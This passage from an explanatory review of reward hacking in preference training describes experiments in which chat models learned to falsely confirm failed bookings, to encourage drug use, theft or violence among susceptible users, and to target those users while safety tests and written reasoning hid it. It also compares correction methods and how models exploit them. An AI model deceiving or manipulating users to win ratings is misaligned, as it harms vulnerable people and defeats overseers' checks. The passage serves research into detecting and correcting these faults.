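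They describe the new faults as mostly different, although stacked questions and long restatements appear on both lists. One new fault was excessive brevity, such as ending a conversation with "Night." The first reward model had encouraged long-windedness. The second had learned from preferred replies that contained none of the listed faults. This could explain the brevity, since a one-word reply contains very few faults of any kind, but this is a guess. A developer who compared the two reward models' accuracy on held-out choices would have seen almost no difference, and no sign that either would fail.

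### Singling out susceptible users

Psychologists, not patients, made the choices that trained the counselling reward. When users give the feedback, the person who rates a reply also wrote the message it answers, so the message can contain clues about what that person will reward. A model can use those clues to treat different raters differently.

Williams and Carroll studied this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight, but the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure. Within a few rounds, it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In another setting, users told a chatbot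 therapist that they felt drawn to drugs, theft or violence, and it learned to encourage them because they gave good ratings when it did.

Few real people would rate a therapist that way, so Williams and Carroll reduced the share of simulated users who did. They gave each user a short background. Some users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest were independent, and only the first group rewarded encouragement. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, the model still singled out the susceptible users when they made up only 2 per cent of the total. It did so even when the background didn't describe anyone as gullible, as long as something else distinguished the groups.

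A developer might miss this behaviour because it barely changes the average rating. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and they rate honest advice 0.3 on average and encouragement 1. A model that encourages only these users raises the overall average by 0.02 × 0.7, or 0.014. Ratings from the other 98 per cent don't offset this gain, because the model's replies to them haven't changed.

The usual safety tests also missed the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. Williams and Carroll mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the test scores, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. The models' written reasoning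 did not reveal the harm either, because it almost always presented the advice as being for the user's own good.

The ratings in these experiments came from language models playing users, with instructions that led them to reward harmful replies, and Williams and Carroll call one of their four settings unrealistic. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared human and simulated users and found that the models were more sycophantic than the human users but less sycophantic than the simulated ones. Simulated users may therefore reward agreement too readily, and the rates in these experiments are poor forecasts of what would happen with real users. The central finding requires only that a few people reward bad advice and that their messages identify them, both of which seem likely.

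Some of the later evidence is indirect, because it doesn't show targeting with real users. Williams and Carroll found the same harmful behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught models to convince real annotators of wrong answers. The self-distillation experiments of 2026 also used simulated users, but those users praised refusals and no reward was involved, so the experiments tested a different risk.

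### What each remedy has to know in advance

Whoever investigated the goblins already suspected the word. The main practical difference between the available methods is whether they require such a suspicion, because a developer can only use methods whose requirements are met.

| Method | What the developer needs first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | Nothing about the fault, only a value for β | Barely notices small changes in wording |
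| Stopping at the benchmark's peak | A measure of quality separate from the reward | Gives up whatever further training could add |
| Comparing scores with and without a feature | A suspected feature | Finds only what someone thought to check |
| Penalty for a known fault | The fault and a reliable detector | Does nothing about other faults |
| Removing features from a recovered reward | 100 to 500 examples of the fault | Comes after the training is finished |
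| Filtering training data with a judge | A judge that recognises harm | Lets subtler harm through |
| Penalties written during training | A capable model to read the replies | Acts only once a habit has appeared |

The distance penalty requires the least preparation and is usually the least effective correction. Beigi and colleagues compared it with their own method, which recovers a reward from a trained model, breaks it into features, subtracts the faulty ones and trains the model again on the corrected reward. The model they tested refused 23.4 per cent of harmless requests. A distance penalty cut this to 18.2 per cent. Their method cut it to 8.2 per cent, and the model still refused about 91 per cent of harmful requests. The comparison was uneven because their method used a set of examples of the fault and the distance penalty used none. Still, the result suggests that a few hundred examples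 are worth collecting when a developer knows what to collect.

For a known fault with a good detector, Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making it more common:

$$c = \max\Big(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

Here m₁ is the average of e^{r/β} over the original model's replies that show the fault, and m₀ is the average over the rest. In the wifi example with β at 0.01, c is 0.027. Subtracting c from the effusive answer's reward keeps that answer at 2 per cent of replies instead of 23, and average quality is 0.89 instead of 0.78. So a very small penalty can be enough if it is applied to the right fault. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not train a model with it.

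Early stopping deserves more attention than it gets. In the counselling experiment, simply keeping the best version from the run without penalties would have given a score of 3.69. Dynalize ended at 3.84, so its advantage over this much cheaper remedy was 0.15 points rather than 0.45. (The comparison is a little kind to early stopping, because the benchmark that picked the best version also graded it.)

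A correction method depends on the evidence available to it as well as the knowledge built into it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits: surface features such as length or flattery, reasoning that looks sound but isn't, weaknesses in the judge, or the tools and records that people use to check the work. Someone reading a batch of replies can notice that most of them start with "Okay". But a false booking confirmation looks exactly like a true one, so the judge can detect it only by seeing that the booking failed.

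### Can a model exploit the correction?

Every remedy that changes the reward adds something else to exploit, as Shapira and colleagues say of their own penalty. Any practical detector of agreement makes mistakes, since people often agree through tone or omission, and training against the detector will tend to exploit those mistakes. Wang and colleagues add that repeated rounds of correction can leave the model and its evaluator with the same blind spots.

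In the wifi example, suppose effusive answers come in two equally common wordings and the detector recognises only one. With β at 0.01, the penalty still helps: average quality is 0.83, compared with 0.78 without a penalty and 0.89 with a perfect one. With β at 0.002, the wording that the detector misses takes over almost completely, and quality falls to 0.40, as it would with no penalty. An incomplete penalty therefore allows some more useful training but does not prevent the eventual failure.

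Correcting a reward can introduce new faults. When Williams and Carroll had a judge remove harmful conversations from the booking data, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which the judge was more likely to let pass. Retraining the counselling reward removed some faults and introduced others. Dynalize keeps adding penalties, but its score still fell from a peak of 3.92 to a final 3.80.

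The objection holds for any fixed list of corrections under enough optimisation. It is weaker against a list that grows as the model changes, but the quality of that list is limited by the model that writes it. GLM 5.2 could recognise a stacked question, but neither it nor the reward could measure whether a patient felt better a month later.
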